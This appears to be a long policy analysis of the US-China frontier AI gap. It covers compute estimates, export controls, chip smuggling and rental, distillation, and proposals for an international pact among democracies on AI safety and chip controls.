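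Some measures give the gap as a percentage instead. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record-low 6%, down from between 10% and 15% over the previous year, after GLM-5.2 topped a ranking for coding (The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*). By late November, another index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, showed a much wider gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, which is 28% lower (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt Chinese models, so part of the difference comes from how the models were measured. A percentage also depends on how hard the tests are, since two models that solve nearly everything will look close.

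Release dates also distort estimates of the lag. American companies often wait months to release their best models, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 ChinaTalk article adds two months to the American lead for this reason, though its author calls that a personal estimate.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. One is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, and the other is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nearly all published figures use the first. If chip controls have recently slowed Chinese developers, the time they need to catch up will have grown before the published figures show it.

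A lag in months also leaves out how many people can use a model. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run, because a company short of chips can still concentrate them on one good model. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that DeepSeek's low prices matter little if the company lacks the chips to serve many customers. Concentrating chips on one model may not keep working, however. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips to train and cites estimates that training a model could take millions by 2030.

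### Five times, 16 times or 50 times the compute

Published estimates of the American advantage in compute differ by a factor of ten, mostly because they count different things.

The lowest estimates compare countries. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of about five to one. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* gives 75% and 15% without citing a source. Both resemble the results of *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), in which Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued large computing clusters by location. They estimated that their list covered only 10% to 20% of the world's total, and Chinese owners have had good reason since 2022 not to disclose their clusters. Counting by location also assigns a cluster in Malaysia to Malaysia even if ByteDance rents all of it.

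The 16-fold figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP). According to ChinaTalk, it compares the compute that the top American AI companies and their Chinese counterparts can use, including what the Chinese companies rent abroad. This is more relevant to who builds the best model than a comparison of national totals, because many of a country's chips are used for other work. The figure probably exceeds five to one both because American developers control a larger share of their country's chips than Chinese developers do and because the American construction boom has widened the gap since 2025.

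80,000 Hours' 50-fold figure is for production. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cited an estimate of this kind from IFP. It expected the United States to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million Nvidia B300 chips in 2026 and Huawei to produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000, so the United States would produce 43 to 111 times as much. China's stock of chips is larger than its production suggests because it includes years of imports. If the imports and rentals stopped, the 16-fold gap would widen towards the production ratio as old chips wore out.

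### Where Chinese compute comes from

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up China's sources of computing power and estimates that they equal 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The estimate includes chips that Chinese companies use remotely. Even if a B300 is worth only two H100s, American production in 2026 alone would be about five times that total.

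Legal imports are hard to count because the rules have changed often. Few H200s reached China before Nvidia stopped shipping them. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026, choosing models just under the export limits and using them for AI.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The low end of that range is close to what indictments and press investigations document directly, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. The median would be about a third of China's compute. These figures measure computing power accumulated over several years, so they are not directly comparable with Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

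Epoch AI's figures imply about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production, or about 1.9 million including smuggled chips. If ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million is right, rented chips could account for most of the remaining 900,000. That fits reasonably well with other estimates of rental, though both totals have wide margins of error and ChinaTalk attributes less to smuggling.

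Rental is growing fastest. According to Singh, IFP projects that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute, which would make rental about 38% of the total, above IFP's projection. Neither IFP's projection nor King's calculation is based on customer records.

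80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to train a model there and fly home with it. If each server had eight H100s, that is 2,400 chips, about three times as many as the November 2026 rule lets a data centre provide without a licence.

By the end of 2027, American chips could supply about two-thirds of Chinese compute, including rented compute, which would make up a third of the total. China's own chips would supply roughly the remaining third. All these projections assume that rental continues to grow, and the November rule could make them wrong.

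### What Huawei can make

Huawei's best chips are much weaker than Nvidia's. Feith says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful, that the ratio could reach 17 by 2027, and that Huawei's new Ascend 950PR still trails Nvidia's H100 from 2022. A year earlier, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures but concluded that serious bottlenecks remained.

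One bottleneck is yield, the share of processors on each silicon wafer that work. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that Huawei's yield had reached nearly 40%, twice what it was a year earlier. At 40%, a wafer with room for 60 processors produces 24 that work, and each Ascend 910C, then Huawei's leading chip, needs two of them. The 40% figure is nearly two years old, and yields usually improve as a factory gains experience.

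Huawei has also relied on processors made outside China. Gregory Allen of CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors that reached Huawei despite the controls, enough for a million 910Cs. Past sales of Huawei chips therefore overstate what Chinese factories can produce.

Memory now seems to limit China's AI chip output more than processors do. Chinese-made memory goes into 16% of Huawei's AI chips this year, so without foreign memory the company could make only about a sixth as many. Chinese memory makers are trying to expand, and growth in their output could be one of the first signs that the controls are losing their effect.

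### Do the controls cause the lag?

At a Beijing conference in January 2026, several Chinese executives named limited computing capacity and export controls as major obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Executives who want government support have some reason to emphasize their difficulties, but these executives also had a reason to play them down, because they had investors to impress that month.

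Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects the gap between releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, and that Chinese data centres couldn't replace it (The Business Times). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to the middle of 2027. This forecast comes from anonymous insiders, but it describes how the controls are supposed to work.

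IFP has estimated how large the gap would be without distillation. Based on how abilities have grown with compute in the past, it estimates that the 16-fold compute advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then uses experiments in distillation, including DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI observes.

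These figures fit a simple rule. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute ratio R is worth 13 ÷ 4, or 3.25 months:

lead in months ≈ 3.25 × log₂ R

By this rule, 6.5 months is worth two doublings, which matches the comparison by 80,000 Hours of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The rule also shows how sensitive the result is to the first number:

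| American advantage in compute | Lead from compute alone (months) | Left for copying to explain if China is 6.5 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10 times | 10.8 | 4.3 |
| 16 times | 13.0 | 6.5 |

If the true ratio is nearer five, distillation can't be making up 6.5 months of China's lag unless something else is holding China back, even though IFP did not get its distillation estimate by subtraction. The ratio between developers is probably the right one to use, but it depends on private companies' chip holdings, which outsiders have to estimate.

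The experiments are the other weak point. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined what happened when DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers. The gain was equivalent to multiplying the compute used in early training by a hundred or more on a mathematics test, but only by several on a test of graduate-level science. Models trained on another model's answers may also do well on the tests they were prepared for and worse elsewhere. Epoch AI guesses that distillation is equivalent to several times the compute across a broad range of abilities, which is consistent with IFP's factor of four but too imprecise to confirm it.

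The benefit of distillation also changes over time. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that Claude was an especially valuable teacher in early 2026 because no other model matched its ability to carry out long tasks with software tools, and that this advantage would fade as others caught up. Models also learn these skills by trial and error, which requires chips too.

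ChinaTalk argues that IFP's estimate is too low because distillation is only part of what a follower gains. It calls all of these gains "drafting", a term from cycling. Followers can buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old, adopt methods that others have paid to test, and sometimes steal secrets. Counting these gains, ChinaTalk estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. The additional gains are plausible, but nobody has measured them separately, and some go to American developers, who read Chinese papers too.

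A second expert, Saif Khan, says the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. He also co-wrote IFP's August report on AI research, so his estimate may not be independent support.

The rule also applies to the larger claims about tighter controls. CFR expects that closing the loopholes would give the United States a lead of years, and Anthropic expects 12 to 24 months. Ending distillation at the present ratio would give a lead of about 13 months. If China also had to rely on its own production, at a ratio of 50, the lead would be about 18 months. A lead of 24 months would require a ratio of nearly 170. So the lower half of Anthropic's range is consistent with IFP's figures, but the upper end would require either much weaker Chinese production or an American lead that grows for other reasons, such as AI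 systems speeding up research.

### What happens if American developers slow down

ChinaTalk considers two ways for the United States to slow AI. Regulators could limit the inputs to new models, such as compute or the use of AI to automate research. Alternatively, companies could keep building at full speed but hold finished models back for longer.

Limiting compute shortens the lead less than one might expect, because each step up in ability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If American developers gave up half of the compute they use to build models, the ratio would fall from 16 to 8, and the lead from compute alone would fall from 13 months to 9.75. The lead left after drafting would be 3.25 months if drafting still recovered 6.5 months, or about 4.9 months if it always recovers half the gap. Giving up three-quarters of the compute would leave a lead of between zero and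 3.25 months. This supports ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up a chunk of the lead without eliminating it, provided that the cut is closer to a half than to three-quarters.

Ordinary safety requirements would set American developers back far less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls requirements to disclose safety policies and test for dangerous abilities "relatively cheap asks". If they took up 2% of American developers' compute, the developers would lose about three days by the same rule.

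In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose thresholds for risky automated research. They say that a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources, including compute, to safety work or serving customers, and that progress under such limits could still be faster than it is today.

Limits on automated research are harder to assess. Epoch AI thinks the speed-up from using AI in AI research is "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" so far, but expects that to change within a few years. If the speed-up becomes large, a country that gives up automated research while its rival continues could lose its lead even with more chips. A follower that depends on copying has less to copy as it gets closer, which gives the leader some protection, but none against a Chinese developer that has learned to automate research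 itself.

Suppose American companies instead keep each new model private for an extra six months. Chinese developers would then learn from models that are six months older. If distillation is as important as IFP thinks, Chinese models could fall from 6.5 months behind the best private American models to about 12.5, while the gap between the models customers can use would stay at about 6.5 months. If distillation is worth only one month, the private lead would barely grow, and the gap customers see would shrink to between 0.5 and 1.5 months.

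In either case the United States would keep its lead in what its companies can build. The commercial risk is greater if distillation matters less, though ChinaTalk argues that American companies' lost revenue wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese ones. Delaying a model's release allows more time for testing before the public gets it, but doesn't give more time before the company builds its successor, because the company can keep using the model internally.

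### The case that controls backfire

Critics argue that the controls push China to develop its own replacements for the technology it can no longer buy. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers now have a strong incentive to develop a fully self-reliant chip supply chain. Jordamøn (2026), in *Two Can Play at That Game*, writes that Beijing learned from three years of restrictions not to buy American AI chips, while Huawei's replacements went into mass production. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, with a target date of 2027.

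This argument is strongest over the long run. A lead of a year or two may not be worth much if it ends with a Chinese supply chain that Washington can't influence. But Beijing set up a national chip fund in 2014 and adopted its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, well before the broad controls of 2022, so the controls can only have accelerated an existing policy. And most large Chinese developers still train on Nvidia chips when they can. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models with Blackwell chips.

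A shortage of chips also rewards developers who find ways to use fewer of them. Kyle Chan testified to Congress that China's AI industry concentrates on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines, partly because it lacks compute and capital. Well-known examples of efficiency work include DeepSeek's methods for reducing memory use and for training models to reason. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times its size.

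But efficiency gains can close the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones. If both can halve the compute a model needs, a 16-fold advantage does not shrink. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, so American companies can adopt them, and some methods save a larger share of compute at larger scale. Epoch AI sees no reason to expect companies with fewer chips to innovate faster, because developers use most of their compute for experiments.

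Efficiency gains that spread to China weaken the controls if the aim is to keep a particular ability out of the country. If the compute needed to build a model that can design a dangerous virus falls by two-thirds each year, China will eventually be able to build one, however advanced American models are by then. The controls can delay this, which leaves more time to prepare defences, but they can't prevent it.

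Other critics say the controls target the wrong contest. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that Chinese factories generate valuable data by using AI, and that open models let them do this without the best chips. Controls on training compute don't restrict this data. Zilan Qian replies in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that such advantages have little to do with the race to build the most capable models. She makes the same point about electricity, which China has in abundance but can't use for AI without chips, and about talent. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Both arguments can be right, because a country can lead in factory robots, which the controls are poorly suited to preventing, while trailing in frontier models.

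The restrictions also cost American companies money that could pay for research. Nvidia loses little for now, but it would lose more if demand fell. Anthropic might give up 5% to 7% of its revenue through its measures against distillation, according to the Hindustan Times. American cloud companies lose rental income. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that Washington may have left cloud rental unregulated on purpose, because rental let the government see what Chinese companies were doing and gave it a threat to use later. When those companies move to Huawei chips at home, Washington can no longer see what they are doing that way.

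### What the next year could show

Even if BIS refused every licence application from data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, the effect on Epoch AI's index might be too small to see. Removing a quarter of Chinese compute would raise the ratio from 16 to about 21, adding only 1.4 months to the lead. Tracking individual companies is a better test. If Moonshot loses its overseas compute and still releases Kimi K4 early in 2027, close behind the American models, the shortage will have mattered less than its own staff expected. If K4 slips to the summer and Moonshot has to ration access, the controls are probably working.

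Distillation should be easier to judge, because IFP estimates that ending it would add several months to the lag. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have sharply reduced it, but Moonshot has started copying models from Google and Meta, according to a source in The Business Times. If Google and Meta tighten their defences too and the lag stays near seven months through 2027, IFP's estimate is too high. Analysts would also need to check whether Chinese progress had slowed, because a burst of American progress would widen the lag even if it hadn't.

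ByteDance offers a rough test of how much Chinese AI companies gain from distillation. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that it would not distil other companies' models, because copying would let it approach the frontier but not pass it. He admitted that the company was falling behind as a result. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a competing report that he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. The test is useful whatever his motive, because ByteDance has more money than Moonshot or Zhipu. If its models fall a year or more behind while those of smaller companies that still distil do not, copying is the most likely reason. If it catches up without copying, the restrictions on distillation will have protected much less than their supporters claim.

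The best test of self-sufficiency is DeepSeek's V5. If it is trained mainly on Huawei chips, comes out on time, and is no more than the usual seven months behind the American frontier, that would be strong evidence for the critics' view, especially if Huawei could make enough chips for DeepSeek's competitors to follow. If DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia chips for the main training run, Chinese hardware isn't yet a substitute.

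## Forming a pact among democracies

American companies are not obliged to use their lead, however long, to slow down. The lead also depends partly on allied governments restricting their own companies' exports. The proposed pact would address both problems with common safety rules and joint export controls. Nobody has drafted a treaty. The proposals so far are essays and policy papers, which differ on who may join, who sets the rules and what happens to a member that breaks them.

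### Versions of the pact

Amodei first described the idea in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay mostly about the benefits of AI. In his "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build AI quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. Eventually its adversaries would be better off accepting the same offer than competing. He proposed no common safety rules for the coalition.

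The coalition that Amodei proposed in June 2026 would have many more duties. Members would test models for dangerous abilities under compatible standards, so that a company could satisfy several governments at once. Their police and intelligence agencies would work together against terrorists who use AI to build weapons. Members would also supply each other with cyberdefences, drones and computing power for classified work. They would have to adopt safeguards against repression similar to those he wants in the United States, which include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to bulk government purchases of personal data. American agencies can still buy such data, so the United States, which would lead the coalition, would have to change its law to comply.

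In return, members would get chips and chipmaking machines, and perhaps faster approval of drugs developed with AI. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs. The essay does not specify a body to settle disputes or a penalty for members that break the rules.

In Amodei's September essay, companies would agree on the safety standards and speed limits among themselves. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, suggests how this might work. If a model could break into software at a certain success rate, for example, its developer would have to pass specified safety checks before going further. Companies could also limit the compute used in a training run or the use of AI to improve AI. Most of the companies concerned are American, so this agreement could start without any foreign government.

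*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) describes in more detail how a pact could be administered. Members would regulate their frontier developers, share the benefits of AI with countries that would otherwise gain little, and coordinate export controls on chips, cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. A central organisation would publish standards, which each member would write into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, and members would review each other. A country that failed to comply would risk expulsion and the loss of access to frontier hardware and software.

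The benefits are meant to compensate poorer countries for accepting the rules. O'Keefe suggests letting them choose among subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for their use, and cash. He warns that a country given chips or weights could leave the agreement and keep them. Access to a model over the internet avoids this problem, because the supplier can cut it off. But the Commerce Department cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's newest models in mid-2026, so a government might not place much value on such access.

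*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 report by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes making trade depend on certification. An international body would certify countries whose regulators oversee AI properly, leaving individual companies to those regulators. Certified countries would refuse imports of goods made with AI in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to them.

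Aviation already works partly this way. In May 2021 the American aviation regulator lowered Mexico's rating after finding that the country's oversight fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until the regulator restored the rating in September 2023. This restriction gave the airlines a strong reason to press their government for better regulation.

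An import rule for AI would be harder to apply. A customs officer can identify an airline's country, but a car or a medicine shows no trace of the model that helped design it. In 2026 companies use AI for so much of their work that a broad rule would cover most trade. A rule limited to AI services would hardly affect a country that exports none. The controls on chips therefore look like the more practical half of the scheme.

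| Proposal | Who may join | What members receive | Who sets the rules | Penalty for breaking them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | Democracies, then supporters | A share of AI's benefits, protection | Not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Democracies, then countries that meet the standards | Chips, machines, defence | Governments, in coordination | Not specified |
| O'Keefe, 2024 | Most states that accept the terms | Chips, AI services, money | A central organisation, with national laws | Expulsion |
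| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Any country that passes certification | Trade in AI products and chips | An international body | Loss of certification |

Amodei's version of the pact has no penalty for breaking the rules, which is a serious gap. If Washington alone decides who has broken them, the other members are in effect accepting American export policy, but giving every member a vote means the United States has to let others help decide where Nvidia may sell.

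### When joining pays

Countries tend to leave work to others when everyone shares the benefit. *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) illustrates this with a simple model of ten equal countries deciding how much to cut their emissions. Each country pays the full cost of its own cuts but gets only a tenth of the benefit, so it makes only 10% of the cuts that would be best for the group. If two countries act together, they share two-tenths of the benefit, so each makes 20% of those cuts.

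Adding members doesn't solve the problem, because the agreed cuts grow with each new member, and so does the amount a country saves by leaving. A country that leaves still benefits from the others' cuts. In this model, only groups of two or three countries are stable.

Nordhaus's solution is a club whose members would charge a modest tariff on everything they import from non-members. For countries outside the club, avoiding the tariff would be worth the cost of cutting emissions. He calculates that small penalties could sustain a large coalition.

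AI safety has a similar free-rider problem. A country with lax rules still benefits when other countries keep their models from causing a disaster. As a penalty, countries that stayed out of the pact would lose access to chips.

Take a hypothetical country that buys chips but doesn't make any. Suppose that following the pact's rules, including the loss of some business with China, would cost it $2 billion a year. Its own compliance makes it slightly safer, which it values at $0.2 billion. Full access to advanced chips is worth $5 billion. Then

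gain from joining = 0.2 + (value of the chip access it would lose outside) − 2.

| Share of the chips' value that outsiders can still get | Loss from staying out | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0 | −$1.8 billion |
| 80% | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | +$0.7 billion |
| 0% | $5 billion | +$3.2 billion |

The country joins only if it would lose at least 36% of the value of the chips by staying out. Smuggling, renting chips in a neighbouring country and Chinese substitutes reduce that loss. The pact therefore depends on the enforcement described earlier, and it would weaken as Huawei's chips improved, even if no member broke the rules.

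To work, a club must also be able to exclude outsiders at little cost to its own members. Chips meet this condition for now, because Nvidia can sell most of what its suppliers produce to customers inside the club. Chipmaking machines don't meet it, because ASML would lose Chinese customers and the Netherlands already has all the ASML machines it wants. For supplier countries like the Netherlands and Japan, joining mostly means giving up sales. Washington would have to offer them something in return, such as guaranteed supplies of American components or a real say over the rules.

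The United States also has a weaker incentive to be cautious than its lead suggests. If an AI disaster harmed countries roughly in proportion to their economies, Americans would get about a quarter of the benefit of their country's caution, while American companies would bear most of the cost of slowing down. Allies therefore have good reason to pay for some of that caution, for example by sharing the burden of chip controls.

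### The laws behind the pact

A government can't promise its partners safe AI if it has no power over its own developers. The United States has no federal law of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the details:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would have to disclose serious incidents.
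2. A government agency, or outsiders it had authorised, would test and audit the models. The authorities could block a model's release, training or internal use if it posed an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. After a large jump in ability, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve its successor. The regulator could extend the wait.
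5. A model that reached a given level of ability would need safeguards to match. Without them, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The fourth principle is the only one that sets a speed limit, and its effect depends on how much AI speeds up research. During a wait of w days, staff would carry on with the older model. If the new model would have made them s times as fast, they could have done the same work in w/s days, so

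time lost = w × (1 − 1/s).

With a 90-day wait, a company loses 15 days if the new model makes research 20% faster, 45 days if it doubles the speed, and 81 days if it makes research ten times as fast. The rule therefore slows companies only a little today and more as AI takes over research, which is when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest. But if research speed doubled with each model and a company produced two models a year, it would lose three months a year. Unless China slowed down too, that would erase the present American lead in a little over two years.

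Companies could also release several small improvements instead of one large one, much as Nvidia built chips just below the export limits. So regulators would have to measure the total gain since the last waiting period.

Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment first. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety incident prompted the delay. These steps make the proposal more credible, though a company can drop a voluntary rule as soon as a competitor catches up.

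The June framework that Anthropic published alongside Amodei's essay is more specific about which companies the law should cover. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the law would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These companies would have to publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

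The European Union's AI Act already presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks, and it imposes extra duties on the model's developer. California's 2025 law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A pact could begin by reconciling laws like these, which would be easier than writing new ones. A fixed threshold would become outdated, though. By the arithmetic used earlier, DeepSeek trained V3, a model close to the best of its time, with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

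State laws also complicate the American position. In June, Anthropic was willing to let Congress override state rules on frontier safety if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. By November, Amodei, its chief executive, wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they had followed the rules.

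### Why companies need legal cover

If Congress passes nothing and the companies agree among themselves to slow down, they could be breaking antitrust law. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat some kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output, as illegal whatever the justification. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a coordinated pause looks very much like one of these, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

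Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it and tells the others, which stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is small, but its competitors may carry on. If the companies sign an agreement, the notices and penalties that make it effective are also good evidence of a conspiracy. A version in which each company contracts separately with the same auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

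Safety may not work as a defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that its members had to avoid competing on price because cheap engineering was dangerous. The court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to arguments about catastrophic risks. But a company that lost could owe three times the damages, and state prosecutors could sue even if the federal government promised not to.

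This explains why Amodei's September essay raised the possibility of government mediation or an antitrust waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". Suspicion is reasonable, because executives who are allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily end up discussing prices or customers too. The companies can do some useful things without a waiver. Holland & Knight thinks a court would view joint safety research much more favorably if each company continued to set its own schedule.

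A law requiring all AI companies to slow down would avoid most of the antitrust problem, since a company that obeys a legal order isn't conspiring with anyone. Legislation is also a better basis for an international pact, because each member could impose the agreed limits under its own law, while an American antitrust waiver would not protect Anthropic or Google from European competition authorities.

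### What earlier export controls achieved

O'Keefe suggests that the pact could start as a modern version of COCOM, the committee through which Western governments kept strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. COCOM operated from 1950 to 1994 and had 17 members at the end. Members agreed on lists of controlled goods, and any member could veto another's request to make an exception for a significant sale. Congress backed this up with a 1951 law that threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the bloc, but in practice presidents made exceptions to keep allies cooperating.

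COCOM had no penalties of its own. In the early 1980s a Japanese company, Toshiba Machine, sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could shape quieter submarine propellers, with control equipment from a Norwegian manufacturer. When the sale was discovered, the United States punished the companies itself, and Congress banned Toshiba Machine's products for three years. The episode shows that a pact without an expulsion rule could still be enforced if its strongest member was willing to punish companies from friendly countries.

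The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM in 1996 and is much weaker. Its 42 members, including Russia, agree on control lists by consensus, so one government can block an addition, but each decides for itself what to export. A pact open to the whole world would face the same trade-off between more members and stricter rules. Several members have responded to the deadlock by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement. In September 2024 BIS let exporters send certain newly controlled items without a licence to countries that had done this, rewarding them with easier trade, as Nordhaus's club would, on a small scale.

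Allied controls on chipmaking machines are the closest precedent for Amodei's coalition. The United States acted in October 2022 and then negotiated with Japan and the Netherlands, which make machines that American companies can't replace. Japan's controls took effect in July 2023, and the first Dutch controls on advanced older-generation lithography machines followed in September. The allies aligned without a treaty, but it took most of a year, and Chinese factories used the time to buy machines. China accounted for 46% of Dutch supplier ASML's machine sales in the third quarter of 2023 and 49% in the first quarter of 2024.

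The Match Act would speed this up by threatening allies with American controls on their companies if negotiations fail. According to Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, Amodei's November essay supports the bill, along with the AI Overwatch and Chip Security acts. The Match Act may well tighten the controls, but it would also show allied governments that Washington will decide for them if they don't agree in time, which makes it harder to present the pact as cooperation between sovereign states.

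### What exists already

Part of the coalition is already forming under the name Pax Silica, a declaration on securing the AI supply chain, from minerals to data centres. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia signed with the United States. The Netherlands attended the launch but did not sign then. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February.

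Most members are useful as suppliers, investors or markets, and two of the early additions are monarchies. The declaration is a political statement that sets no common safety tests, has no rule against AI-powered repression, and doesn't oblige anyone to give up sales to China. Washington has therefore found partners for the supply-chain half of Amodei's plan by leaving out the half about safety.

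The White House has shown little interest in the proposed pact. Trump rejected a slowdown in September, and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei welcomed the accord as a step towards his own proposals, but it is legally unenforceable (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). The administration also promotes exports of complete packages of American chips, models and cloud services, an approach Amodei criticised in his June essay for treating AI as an ordinary trade matter.

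The Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. That improves the chances of a bill based on the five principles, but Trump could veto it, and his term runs until January 2029. A pact with binding safety rules therefore seems unlikely before then unless he changes his mind. In the meantime, governments could prepare common tests and incident reports, which need no treaty.

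### Brazil and Indonesia

The November 2026 rule lists five countries as diversion risks, including Indonesia and Brazil, two of the world's largest democracies. The United States treats both more strictly than it treats the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, although a coalition that hopes to draw in the rest of the world would want the two democracies to join early.

BIS has a reasonable concern. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that an Indonesian telecoms company had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, for use by a Chinese AI company. Free elections are a poor guide to who rents a country's servers. If the purpose is to keep chips from China, it makes sense to judge Indonesia by its customs enforcement and its data centres.

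But then democracy can't be the main test for membership. The coalition could admit countries based on their record of enforcement, which BIS already considers when it reviews licence applications, and treat political safeguards as a separate requirement. Published conditions for leaving the risk list would give Brazil and Indonesia something to work towards. For now, they must control who uses the chips, which is the pact's main demand, without getting unrestricted access in return.

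Earlier advice to the administration took partnership with such countries more seriously. CNAS (2025) recommended that Washington design AI partnerships with strategic partners, including Brazil. Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping tiers of countries but treating India, Israel and Poland better, and using chips as leverage in deals with states that could side with either the United States or China. It also warned that too much control would shut American companies out of major markets. Brazil and Indonesia both belong to BRICS, which includes China and Russia, so they can plausibly seek other partners if the American offer is poor.

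### Who benefits and who sets the pace

Amodei's critics on the right see his plan as a cartel. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would protect Anthropic from new competitors. It adds that METR, which Amodei wants to have inspect AI companies, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the plan to letting drug companies design the approval process for cheap copies of their products, and raises particular concern about the effect on open models.

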